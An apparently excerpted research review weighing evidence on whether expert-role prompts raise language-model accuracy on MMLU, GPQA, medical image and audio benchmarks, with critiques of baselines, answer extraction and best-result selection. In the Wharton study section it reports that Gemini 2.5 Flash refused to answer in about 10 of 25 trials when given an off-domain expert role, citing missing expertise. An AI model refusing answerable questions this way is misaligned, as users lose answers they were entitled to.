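Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested bare roles on a much larger scale and later extended the experiment to newer models. They tried 162 roles, including physicist, lawyer, grandmother and chatbot, on 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects. The nine open-weight models came from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

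Each role appeared in four wordings. "You are a lawyer" assigned the role to the model, "You are talking to a lawyer" assigned it to the user, and the other two began with "Imagine". For most models, the role went in the system message and the control prompt had no system message. Prompts with and without a role asked for only the option number, so a role could not improve accuracy by getting the model to write out its reasoning.

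In a regression across the models, none of the 162 roles produced significantly higher accuracy than the control. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy. No role significantly changed the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter or 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

Matching the role to the subject made little difference. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with roles from the question's own field than with roles from other fields, a statistically significant difference. Because this compares one role with another, a lawyer role could do slightly better than a doctor role on law questions without either improving on a prompt with no role.

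For many individual questions, at least one role produced the right answer when the control prompt did not. If a researcher picks the best role for each question after seeing the answer key, accuracy rises well above the control. But with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some will succeed by luck. Choosing among roles is useful in practice only if someone can pick the right one in advance, and Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to do this. One chose the role whose wording was most similar to the question. Another used a classifier to identify the question's field, which it did correctly 78.1% of the time, and then chose the role from that field with the highest accuracy on training questions. A third tried to predict the best role directly.

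Most of these methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The second method failed even though it usually recognized the subject, which suggests that knowing the subject helped little. The results look more like small, mostly random effects of changing the prompt than like the right role bringing out expertise in the model.

However, these prompts named a role without describing the person as skilled, as in "You are a physicist", and MMLU is easier than the tests now used to compare leading models. A later study addressed both limitations.

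### World-class experts, laypeople and toddlers

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, tested six models on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65% on it. The MMLU-Pro questions cover engineering, law and chemistry and have ten options each. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six are much less capable than the best current models, but only some of them reason by default.

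The study had twelve prompt conditions.

| Condition | What the prompt added |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Expert (eight versions) | A "world-class expert" in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, math, economics or history |
| Layperson | A layperson without special training in the subject |
| Young child | A child who sometimes mixes things up |
| Toddler | A four-year-old who believes that the moon is made of cheese |

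Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1.0. This gave 4,950 replies per model and prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy. The one significant gain was 9.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the role of a young child. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses.

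Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, scoring higher on MMLU-Pro with all five of the expert roles that the report compares there. The engineering role added 8.9 points. The consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, but the roles share most of their wording and one baseline, so the five results are not independent. The model was also given the engineering role for law and chemistry questions, so the gain need not have come from engineering knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model from the same family, did not benefit, and Basil and colleagues treat the gains as a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

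They also sorted the expert roles by how well they matched each question. For a physics question, a physics expert was in-domain, a math expert was adjacent and an economics expert was unrelated. None of the three groups, not even the in-domain one, scored significantly above the baseline on GPQA Diamond.

Expert roles from the wrong field sometimes lowered scores, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash the cause was refusals. Given such a role, the model declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. If its other replies were as accurate as usual, refusals at that rate would cut a score of 60% to about 35% without any loss of knowledge.

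Roles that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse with all three such roles, and GPT-4o did worse in the toddler role. The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. These losses show that the roles did affect the models' answers. The expert roles most likely failed to help because the models were already answering as well as they could.

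Basil and colleagues used GPQA's default system prompt, which calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", and they mention no exception for the baseline. The study therefore seems to compare a prompt that calls the model intelligent with one that also calls it a world-class physicist. This is a fair test of whether an expert role adds anything to a general statement of competence, which many products include, but it cannot show whether the general statement itself raises accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had a control without a system message, and their list of roles included "helpful assistant", which gave no significant gain either. A large effect from the general statement is therefore unlikely, at least on direct-answer questions.

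The study could also have missed small effects. Repeating each question 25 times reduces noise from variable replies but does not add questions. The 95% confidence interval for the engineering expert's gain on Gemini 2.0 Flash runs from 3.3 to 14.8 points. With intervals that wide, the study would usually miss a true gain of two or three points. The results rule out the dramatic improvements some users expect, but a slight improvement is still possible.

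### A measured drop in accuracy

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), a University of Southern California study, reached a more negative conclusion. It tested six small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote twelve personas in three lengths, from short labels such as "You are a mathematician" to descriptions of about 150 tokens.

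People quote this study as finding 71.6% accuracy on MMLU without a persona and 68.0% with one. The 68.0% is for the shortest personas, and accuracy with the longest was 66.3%. The two quoted figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B alone, because its baseline in the detailed results is 71.7% and the next highest baseline among the five models listed there is 68.4%. The size of the drop varied across those results.

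| Model | No persona | Matched expert | Change (points) | Average of all twelve personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | −2.7 | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | −1.4 | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | −22.1 | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | −2.6 | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | −18.2 | 35.1% |

With 14,042 questions, even the smaller drops are probably not sampling noise, but it is less clear that they measure the effect of expertise. The researchers had no expert persona for two of MMLU's four subject groups, social sciences and "other", and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, the matched scores in the two remaining groups, STEM and humanities, are identical to the baseline, so the entire 2.7-point drop comes from the groups that used the assistant persona.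 The researchers nevertheless report that accuracy fell in all four groups, and they do not explain the discrepancy in the paper.

The scoring method may also have affected the results. The researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, instead of having the models write answers. This method returns a letter even when the model would have written something else. A persona that makes a model more likely to begin with a sentence could therefore change the probabilities of the letters without changing the model's knowledge.

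With the "helpful assistant" persona, Llama-3.1-8B's score in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its score in the "other" group fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. A loss of knowledge is unlikely to take a model below chance in one group of subjects and leave it nearly intact in another, so a bias toward particular answer letters is a more plausible explanation.

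Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a persona activates the model's instruction-following mode, which then interferes with recalling facts from training. Their evidence for this "possible explanation" is indirect. Longer personas reduced accuracy more, and models with more training on system prompts lost more accuracy. They did not examine the models' internal activity. They also did not test neutral text of the same length, so the drop could be a response to any long or unusual system message. The last column of the table fits this reading, since personas chosen without regard to the subject reduced accuracy about as much as matched ones.

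Their control prompts also show that a baseline's system message can affect its score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% with its default system message and 64.0% with an empty one, while Qwen2.5-7B's score hardly changed. The choice of system message could therefore have affected the Wharton baseline too, though the effect probably depends on the model.

The study also conflicts with earlier evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU questions when the model had to write an option number. The measured drop is therefore best read as a result for small models under one scoring method, and it does not establish that expert roles damage factual recall in general.

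The "alignment" in the paper's title refers mainly to style and safety. A "safety monitor" persona raised models' refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one set of 79 prompts. On a conversational test scored by an AI judge, expert personas improved scores for writing, role-play and extracting information, but lowered them for coding and humanities. Each category had only ten questions, so the individual changes are uncertain.

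### Answers that look more expert

A role could still improve answers in ways that a multiple-choice test cannot measure. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects with 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question four times, once with no role, once with a general expert role, and once with each of the roles that two automatic methods chose from a list of 38. The better method shortlisted similar roles and had another model, Gemini Flash, pick one. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

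| Quality | No role | General expert | Selected role (better method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Accuracy did not improve. The average barely changed because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly canceled out. The selected roles produced longer answers with more caveats and specialist vocabulary, which explains why the answers seemed deeper but were harder to read.

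Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Answers written with the selected role scored slightly higher than answers without a role, 4.40 to 4.38, when someone asked for advice, for example about chest pain when climbing stairs. They scored lower, 4.32 to 4.44, when someone asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Answers with the selected roles also scored higher in medicine and psychology, where many people want caution and structure.

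The researchers had written the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so part of the gain in depth comes from the model following instructions. The judge may also have scored technical language as expertise, a risk that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The judge was itself a model, and it rated the accuracy of another model's answers without an answer key. Still, the experiment offers a plausible reason why expert roles remain popular. An answer full of caveats and correct terminology reads like a specialist's, so a user who cannot check the facts may assume it is accurate.

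### What could reconcile the positive and null results

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that new work still reports large gains, in this case up to 44 points across tests of 20 models on seven text benchmarks. Its main prompt combines the role with a reasoning instruction, telling the model that it is an expert and should use its knowledge "to think step-by-step before answering". The researchers also compared this prompt with a plain "Let's think step by step", but the two prompts differ in wording and position as well as in the role.

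The 44-point gain was for Gemma3-12B on AQuA, where accuracy rose from 23.2% with the plain step-by-step prompt to 67.3% with the role prompt. AQuA questions have five options, so the lower score is close to guessing, yet the model answered more than 85% of grade-school math problems correctly with the same plain prompt. Khan and colleagues took the first suitable token in each reply as the answer. For AQuA, that is the first capital letter from A to E, which can easily come from the working instead of the final answer. The role prompt probably changed the layout of the replies so that the program found the right letter more often, rather than improving the model's algebra.

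Another of their results supports this suspicion. Gemma2-9B scored 3.9% on AQuA when it played a poet. Guessing would give about 20%, so the scoring program must have failed to extract answers from most of the replies or systematically extracted the wrong ones. The politician role scored slightly higher on AQuA than the best expert role with both GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

Selecting the best result adds to the apparent gains. For each model and benchmark, the researchers reported only the best combination of role and position in the prompt. For most open-weight models, they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions, or six combinations. If none of the six had any real effect and each measured change had independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still show an average gain of about 2.5 points. With eight roles in three positions, as for GPT-4o-mini,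 that gain would be about 4 points. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the combination on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

In a smaller experiment, Khan and colleagues removed the step-by-step instruction and kept the role, testing six models. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, all six improved, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. On AQuA, three improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, two improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 13.8 points to a gain of 19.6. The roles and positions were again the ones that had worked best, so even the modest TriviaQA gains may be partly due to that selection.

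The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. GPT-3.5 often answered without showing any working unless something prompted it to explain, and giving it a teacher's role did that. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected a lot from personas when language models were new, but that the choice "matters less today". However, Zheng and colleagues found no gain in FLAN-T5, which is older than the 2023 version of GPT-3.5, probably because their prompt allowed no working. And in the role-only experiment, the much newer GPT-4o-mini gained 12.6 points on AQuA, about as much as GPT-3.5 had gained from the full role-play exchange. A plain step-by-step prompt added only 2 points there, so either the role had an effect that an instruction to reason did not, or the scoring rule treated the two kinds of reply differently.

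Task type matters too, but the studies do not agree on how. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. Their effect tended to be positive or neutral in history and negative or neutral in physics and engineering. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hu and colleagues that roles damage the recall of facts, since history questions depend heavily on recall. The TriviaQA gains do not fit that claim either.

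The same study suggests that a role may help when it carries information about the question. Some roles were fixed for a whole task, such as an expert in math, while another model wrote others for each question, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". Across all models and tasks, the fixed roles had no significant effect, but the more specialized of the tailored roles produced significant gains. A tailored role gives the model a hint by naming the question's topic. Stating the topic without a role, as in "This question is about the ceiling function", might work equally well, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test that.

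One study tested details that should not matter, such as giving the model a name or a favorite color. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure reflects the worst of twelve names or six colors, so it exaggerates the typical effect, just as picking the best role exaggerates a gain. Even so, comparing one expert role with no role cannot show whether a change in accuracy comes from the expertise or from adding any sentence to the prompt.

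The four prompts for the circuit question in the opening section nearly isolate the effect of the role, because they vary the role and the step-by-step instruction separately. A full test would also need a neutral sentence of the same length as the role, a role chosen before anyone sees the results, and an answer extractor that works equally well on all the replies. None of the studies above meets all these conditions, and all of them used only text. Tests in medicine, where some researchers report large gains from a doctor's role, also need to separate the role from everything added with it.

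## Why do some medical studies report large gains from a doctor's role?

*MAM* (Zhou, Song and Shen, 2025) reports that giving a model a physician's role raised its accuracy on all ten medical datasets tested, by 5.0 to 38.5 percentage points. Controlled tests of role prompts on general text benchmarks mostly found no gain, so either role prompts work unusually well in medicine or the *MAM* experiment measured the effect of something besides the role.

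In MAM, copies of a model act as a general practitioner, specialists, a radiologist, an assistant who searches the web and a director who settles the diagnosis. The role experiment, a preliminary study that motivated this design, compared a "Direct" prompt with an "Assigned Roles" prompt. It used a different small open model for each kind of data: Medichat-Llama3-8B for text, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B for images, Qwen-Audio-Chat for audio and VideoLLaMA2-7B for video. The last two columns of the table come from a later experiment in the same paper, which built the full system one part at a time, starting with roles.

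| Dataset | Material (cases) | Direct | Assigned role | Gain (points) | Gain from roles, later experiment | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Exam questions (200) | 30.8% | 50.6% | +19.8 | +0.2 | 40.0% |
| PubMedQA | Research questions (200) | 48.5% | 87.0% | +38.5 | +21.0 | 84.0% |
| PathVQA | Pathology images (200) | 40.1% | 46.6% | +6.5 | +5.9 | 47.6% |
| PMC-VQA | Images from medical papers (200) | 24.0% | 29.0% | +5.0 | +2.0 | 32.5% |
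| DeepLesion | CT scans (225) | 11.1% | 40.0% | +28.9 | +22.7 | 35.1% |
| NIH | Chest X-rays (215) | 12.6% | 50.7% | +38.1 | +23.4 | 58.6% |
| Brain Tumor | MRI scans (394) | 80.2% | 98.2% | +18.0 | +12.2 | 97.9% |
| Heartbeat | Heart sounds (461) | 43.9% | 62.5% | +18.6 | +0.2 | 64.0% |
| SoundDr | Respiratory sounds (240) | 25.0% | 45.4% | +20.4 | +7.9 | 47.9% |
| MedVidQA | Instructional videos (284) | 55.3% | 69.7% | +14.4 | +2.7 | 74.3% |

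The gain on PMC-VQA is ten questions and could be chance. Most of the other gains are far too large to be chance, but they are hard to reconcile with the later experiment. The full system, with roles, discussion and web search, scores 40.0% on MedQA, 10.6 points below the score reported for the same model with a role alone. In the later experiment, adding roles raised MedQA accuracy only from 30.8% to 31.0%. Across the ten datasets, the average gain from roles is 20.8 points in the first experiment and 9.8 in the later one. The later experiment uses the system's several agents instead of one physician, which may explain some of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues do not discuss it. They also report two direct scores for Heartbeat, 43.9% and 34.9%.

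Another of their results raises further doubt. They had the models produce three diagnoses per case under the role prompt, kept the cases where at least one was right, and calculated how often a random pick among the three would be correct. Dropping the cases where all three were wrong can only raise that figure, so it should be at least as high as the role prompt's ordinary accuracy. But it is 55.1% on Brain Tumor, compared with 98.2% in the role experiment, and 54.0% on PubMedQA, compared with 87.0%. Asking the models for varied diagnoses would lower the figure, but the researchers do not mention doing so.

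### A baseline close to guessing

The MedQA questions have four options, so the direct score of 30.8% is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. A baseline that low may mean that the model knows little medicine, that it needs to reason before answering, or that the scoring program often fails to recognize its answers. An added instruction could fix either of the last two problems without improving the model's medical knowledge.

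The image results suggest that unrecognized answers were common. The DeepLesion question lists eight labels for a lesion, such as liver, lung and soft tissue, so picking one at random would be right about 12% of the time. In the paper's comparison of other models, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 3.6% and LLaVA-7B scored 2.6%. Models that score so far below chance are probably giving many answers that match none of the listed labels. HuatuoGPT-Vision's direct score was 11.1%, or one in nine. The researchers drew their 225 cases from nine categories, so if each had 25 cases, a model could get that score by giving every scan the same label.

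### What came with the role

Zhou and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the role prompt, but the appendix contains many prompts and does not identify the one they used in this experiment. It also omits the direct prompt. Two of the printed prompts could have supplied the role, and both do much more than name a profession.

The first prompt asks the model, as a general practitioner, to write a system prompt that assigns tasks to specialists and specifies the examinations they need. The second tells the model "You are a" specialist, lists those tasks, and asks for its views on the question. Its sample output has assessment steps, three possible answers with a reason for each, and a conclusion, so the second prompt is in effect a chain-of-thought prompt with a role at the top. If the direct prompt asked only for an answer, the gain attributed to the role includes the effect of the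 reasoning.

The role-writing prompt also includes the output of an earlier classification step. For images, the model must name the body part shown in a single word, choosing from brain, bone, abdomen, mediastinum, liver, lung, kidney, soft tissue and pelvis. All eight DeepLesion labels are on that list. If the role experiment included this step, the model had in effect already answered the DeepLesion question, in an easily scored format, before it took on the role. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiment included the step, or whether both conditions used the same output format.

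Reasoning instructions are a more plausible explanation for the text gains than for the image gains. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts in seven models on five medical image benchmarks, including PathVQA and PMC-VQA. CoT lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs. The average loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model, and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5.1.

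Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to poor perception. They argue that a model that describes a subtle finding poorly in its first lines then reasons from that description. On one benchmark, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B the location of the relevant region and a description written by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with CoT and from 71.9% to 84.4% with direct answers, which closed the gap between the two. This result fits their explanation, although some descriptions may have nearly given away the answer. If CoT tends to hurt accuracy on medical images, MAM's gains of 29 points on CT scans and 38 on chest X-rays more likely come from the extra classification step or from answers that the program could finally match.

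### Separating the role from the reasoning

The four prompts for the circuit question form a two-by-two test, which covers every combination of the two instructions. Suppose a model gets these invented scores:

| | No CoT | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| **No role** | 50 | 57 |
| **Role** | 51 | 57.5 |

A study that compares only "neither" with "both" finds a gain of 7.5 points and may credit all of it to the role. The other two cells show that CoT alone adds 7 points. The role adds 1 point without CoT and only 0.5 once CoT is present. The interaction is the amount by which CoT changes the role's effect:

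57.5 − 51 − 57 + 50 = −0.5

An interaction near zero means that the two effects roughly add up. A large negative interaction would mean that they overlap, as they would if the role worked mainly by getting the model to write out its reasoning. That seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 on the letter-joining task, where the role made the model write out its steps.

Measuring effects this small takes many questions. A sample of 200 questions, as in the CoT experiment on MMMU, gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 8,000 questions. A two-by-two test with MAM's sample size could show whether the role adds 20 points, but it could not reliably distinguish an effect of 0.5 points from one of 5.

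Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, ran a pre-registered test of this kind on images, though neither part of the prompt they varied was a role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the direction of each of the 61 letter E's on an eye chart. The full prompt included a rule for working out the direction from the letter's shape and an instruction not to reason freely before answering. It scored 98.6%, against 74.8% for a minimal prompt, but those two scores alone don't show which part helped. Removing the rule cut the score to 50.1%, far below the minimal prompt, so the remaining text was harmful on its own. Removing only the restriction on reasoning changed the score by at most 2.3 points on any type of chart, which suggests that the rule accounted for nearly all of the gain.

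The same researchers repeated the test with 16 mammogram crops, each shown in four orientations. The rule added 14.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval, from −3.1 to 29.7, includes zero. A component test's result on simple images may therefore not carry over to clinical ones, and a role would need testing on the kind of image in the benchmark.

### Why answer format needs its own control

Because of the extraction failures described earlier, a change in format can raise a score without changing any diagnosis. Suppose a model is right in 60% of cases, and a request for a one-word label raises the share of readable replies from 80% to 98%. If unreadable replies count as wrong and are equally common among right and wrong diagnoses, the score rises from 48% to about 59%. If the same prompt also includes "You are an expert radiologist", the gain appears to come from the role.

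A researcher can fix this by ending all four prompts with the same instruction, such as to write "Answer:" and the chosen label on the last line, and varying only whether the model reasons before that line. The researcher should also report how many replies to each prompt were unreadable. To measure the effect of format itself, the researcher can add format as a third factor, which makes eight prompts.

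Strict formats do not always help. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) compares nine prompts for labeling chest X-rays with MedGemma-4B, a small medical model. A free-form narrative prompt performed best, while some more rigid templates produced worse labels and replies that the program could not decode. In *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on 177 laboratory images, open-ended questions led to higher accuracy than prompts listing 20 possible diagnoses. Asking for a description and then reasoning, in a two-step prompt, helped the best models on blood smears but made little difference on urine and parasite images.

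The CoT losses that Wu and colleagues measured also need this control. They told the model to answer with "a single word or phrase" in the direct prompt, but to put its final answer in a box in the CoT prompt. Some of the loss could come from this difference in answer format, particularly on questions without fixed options.

### Tests of a role on medical images

Sharma, Alagha and colleagues (2025) varied the role while holding the output format constant in *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design*. They used nine prompts to detect invasive cancer in 3,507 slides of digestive tissue. One prompt began "You are an expert pathologist", and another was almost the same without the role.

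The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cancerous slide above a random non-cancerous one, so 0.5 is chance. The expert pathologist prompt had the lowest AUC of the nine prompts in two of the three models, 0.523 in Quilt-Net and 0.736 in CONCH, so the matched prompt without the role did at least as well in both. A second prompt with a pathologist role scored 0.589 in Quilt-Net and 0.915 in CONCH. The third model, Quilt-LLaVA, is the most like a chat model, and it did well with both role prompts. Quilt-Net selects the label text most similar to the image, so it cannot follow an instruction to act as a pathologist, and its low score is weak evidence of how a chat model would respond.

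In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested more capable general models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their 200 images show either typical anatomy or a rare variant, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one, and answering the questions takes little more than counting or locating what is visible. Telling the models that they were medical experts and should ignore "population biases" did not improve accuracy on either kind of image for any of the eight models.

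A second prompt used the same role but warned that the image might show rare anatomy. It raised accuracy on the rare variants by 4 to 14 points in seven models and lowered it by 6 in the eighth. Since both prompts included the role, the warning probably caused these changes. A much stronger hint, which gave the correct unusual answer as the likely one, raised GPT-5's accuracy on rare variants from 44% to 95%. When the prompt suggested a wrong unusual answer for typical images, accuracy on those fell from 80% to 42%.

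Mayer and colleagues also tried a step-by-step instruction in three of the models, and the large gap between typical and rare anatomy remained. They did not test all four combinations of the role and that instruction, and Sharma's team allowed no written reasoning. Both studies are evidence against a large benefit from the role alone on medical images, but neither can show whether a role helps a model that is also asked to reason.

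### A role can change which answer a model prefers

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports one carefully controlled medical experiment that found a large gain. The researchers changed only one sentence, "You are a" followed by the role, and kept the rest of the prompt and the answer extraction fixed. Five medical language models read case descriptions and chose whether each patient should stay home, get routine care or get emergency care. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, and from 201 people with routine complaints.

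Giving the models the role of an emergency department physician or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. The net improvement across all cases was modest. The medical roles also made the models choose emergency care more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. Such a shift raises accuracy on emergency cases and lowers it on routine ones, even if the model understands the cases no better than before.

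The role's title contains the word "emergency", which also names one of the options, so the sentence may have worked partly as a hint. A family doctor's role would help to test this, but Abdullahi and colleagues did not include one. A role that shifts the model toward one answer could raise its score on a benchmark where that answer is especially common. To detect such a shift, researchers would need to report how often the model chose each answer with and without the role, as well as its accuracy.

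### What a described role changes about seeing

Assigning a model a radiologist's role would be most valuable if it helped the model notice more in a scan. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested whether describing a viewer changes what a model gets from an image. Its personas included people with impaired vision or hearing, but no medical experts.

In the main test, 14 models named objects in photos. Giving the models a persona with poor eyesight in the prompt did not change any model's accuracy. When the prompt described the most severe level of poor eyesight, the models named 84% to 98% of the clear photos correctly, while people who saw photos with the matching blur did no better than chance. Blurring the photos lowered accuracy in all 14 models, and in seven the loss was as large as in people. Chen also found that a simple classifier could identify the object from the internal activity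 of three open models equally well with and without the persona, but much less well when the photo was blurred.

The personas did change other answers. In a reading test where the prompt stated the print size as a number, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped reading close to the eyesight level stated in the persona for 50 of 56 people. Its stopping points predicted those people's actual reading limits no better than copying the stated level would have. On visual illusions, a young-adult persona raised Gemini's susceptibility from 20% to 84% of the human level but barely affected Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. Chen proposes that a persona can lead a model to recall how such a person would answer without changing what the model perceives.

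By the same reasoning, a radiologist's role might change how readily a model calls a shadow suspicious, but it probably would not help the model detect a fracture it had missed. The blur test cannot show this directly, because it was designed to remove an ability rather than add one, and the clear photos were so easy that accuracy had little room to rise. A direct test would use difficult scans, compare a radiologist's role with a neutral sentence of the same length, and check both whether the model locates more abnormalities and whether it names more of them correctly.

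## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's score, even a sentence unrelated to roles or reasoning. Judging a gain from an expert role therefore requires knowing how much other wording changes move scores. In *Promptception* (September 2025), Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan measured this with 61 prompts and ten multimodal models.

The prompts fall into 15 categories. Some change only the layout, for example by writing an option as "(A)" instead of "A." Others misspell or lengthen the instruction, or add the promise of a tip, the threat of a penalty, a role or a request for step-by-step reasoning. Two of the prompts are for videos only, which leaves 59 for images. The baseline is the simplest prompt, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." It is almost identical to MMMU-Pro's own direct prompt.

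A few prompts change more than the wording. One adds a claim that option C has been right in 70% of similar questions, and another adds answer options such as "Not sure". The full spread of scores therefore overstates the effect of harmless rewording.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open-weight models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, none of which reason by default. They used MMStar (1,500 questions that require seeing an image), MMMU-Pro (1,730 questions with four options each) and MVBench (4,000 questions about videos). They tested two of the open-weight models only on MMStar.

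### Two ways to summarize the scores

The trimmed mean reduces the influence of unusual prompts. The researchers sort a model's N scores from lowest to highest, drop the k lowest and the k highest, and average the rest:

Trimmed mean = (1/(N − 2k)) × Σ Xᵢ, for i from k + 1 to N − k

Here Xᵢ is the i-th lowest score and k is 10% of N, rounded. With 59 prompts, k is 6, so 47 scores remain in the average. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt, and its trimmed mean was 57.8%. For this model, 49 of the other 58 prompts gave a higher score than the simplest one.

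GPT-4o's five highest scores, from 64.6% to 68.0%, came from the four step-by-step prompts and one that asked for the answer on the last line. The trimmed mean excludes all five, and also the lowest score, 39.6%, which came from the role of a careless student. The trimmed mean of 57.8% therefore mostly reflects prompts that did not get GPT-4o to reason. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored almost nine points higher.

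The second measure, percentage relative accuracy (PRA), expresses a score X as a percentage of the same model's baseline score X_b:

PRA = 100 × X / X_b

GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the baseline prompt and 66.5% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, so its PRA for the step-by-step prompt is 100 × 66.5 / 53.5, or about 124. That is a relative rise of 24% but an absolute rise of 13 points. PRA lets the researchers average results across models and benchmarks of different difficulty, but it depends entirely on one baseline prompt, so a model that does badly with that prompt will seem to gain from almost any other. For open models, the researchers also left PRA values below 80 out of the averages, so those averages exclude the worst failures.

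The abstract reports accuracy deviations of "up to 15%". The closest match in the detailed results is a 14.5-point spread for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, across five prompts that differ only in how they ask for the answer. Some spreads across all the prompts are larger. GPT-4o's four-option scores range from 51.5% to 68.0%, even excluding the careless-student prompt. At the other extreme, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's scores range only from 41.5% to 44.2%.

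### What moved the scores

The following scores are for the four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 53.5% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| Letter only | 52.7% | 55.7% | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| "Answer:" and the letter | 61.3% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 43.9% |
| "Answer:" and the letter, on the last line | 66.2% | 65.8% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
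| Step by step | 66.5% | 65.9% | 58.8% | 43.6% |
| Computer vision professor | 60.6% | 55.5% | 58.0% | 43.1% |
| Seasoned politician | 58.0% | 54.6% | 58.4% | 42.8% |
| Careless student | 39.6% | 18.3% | 54.7% | 43.1% |
| Trimmed mean of all prompts | 57.8% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 43.0% |

GPT-4o scored 8.6 points higher when told to write "Answer:" and the letter than when told to write only the letter. Telling it to put that line last, which implies that it may write something first, added another 4.9 points. Explicitly asking it to think step by step added only 0.3 more. For Gemini, the instruction to put the answer on the last line added 7.9 points, and the step-by-step request added 0.1.

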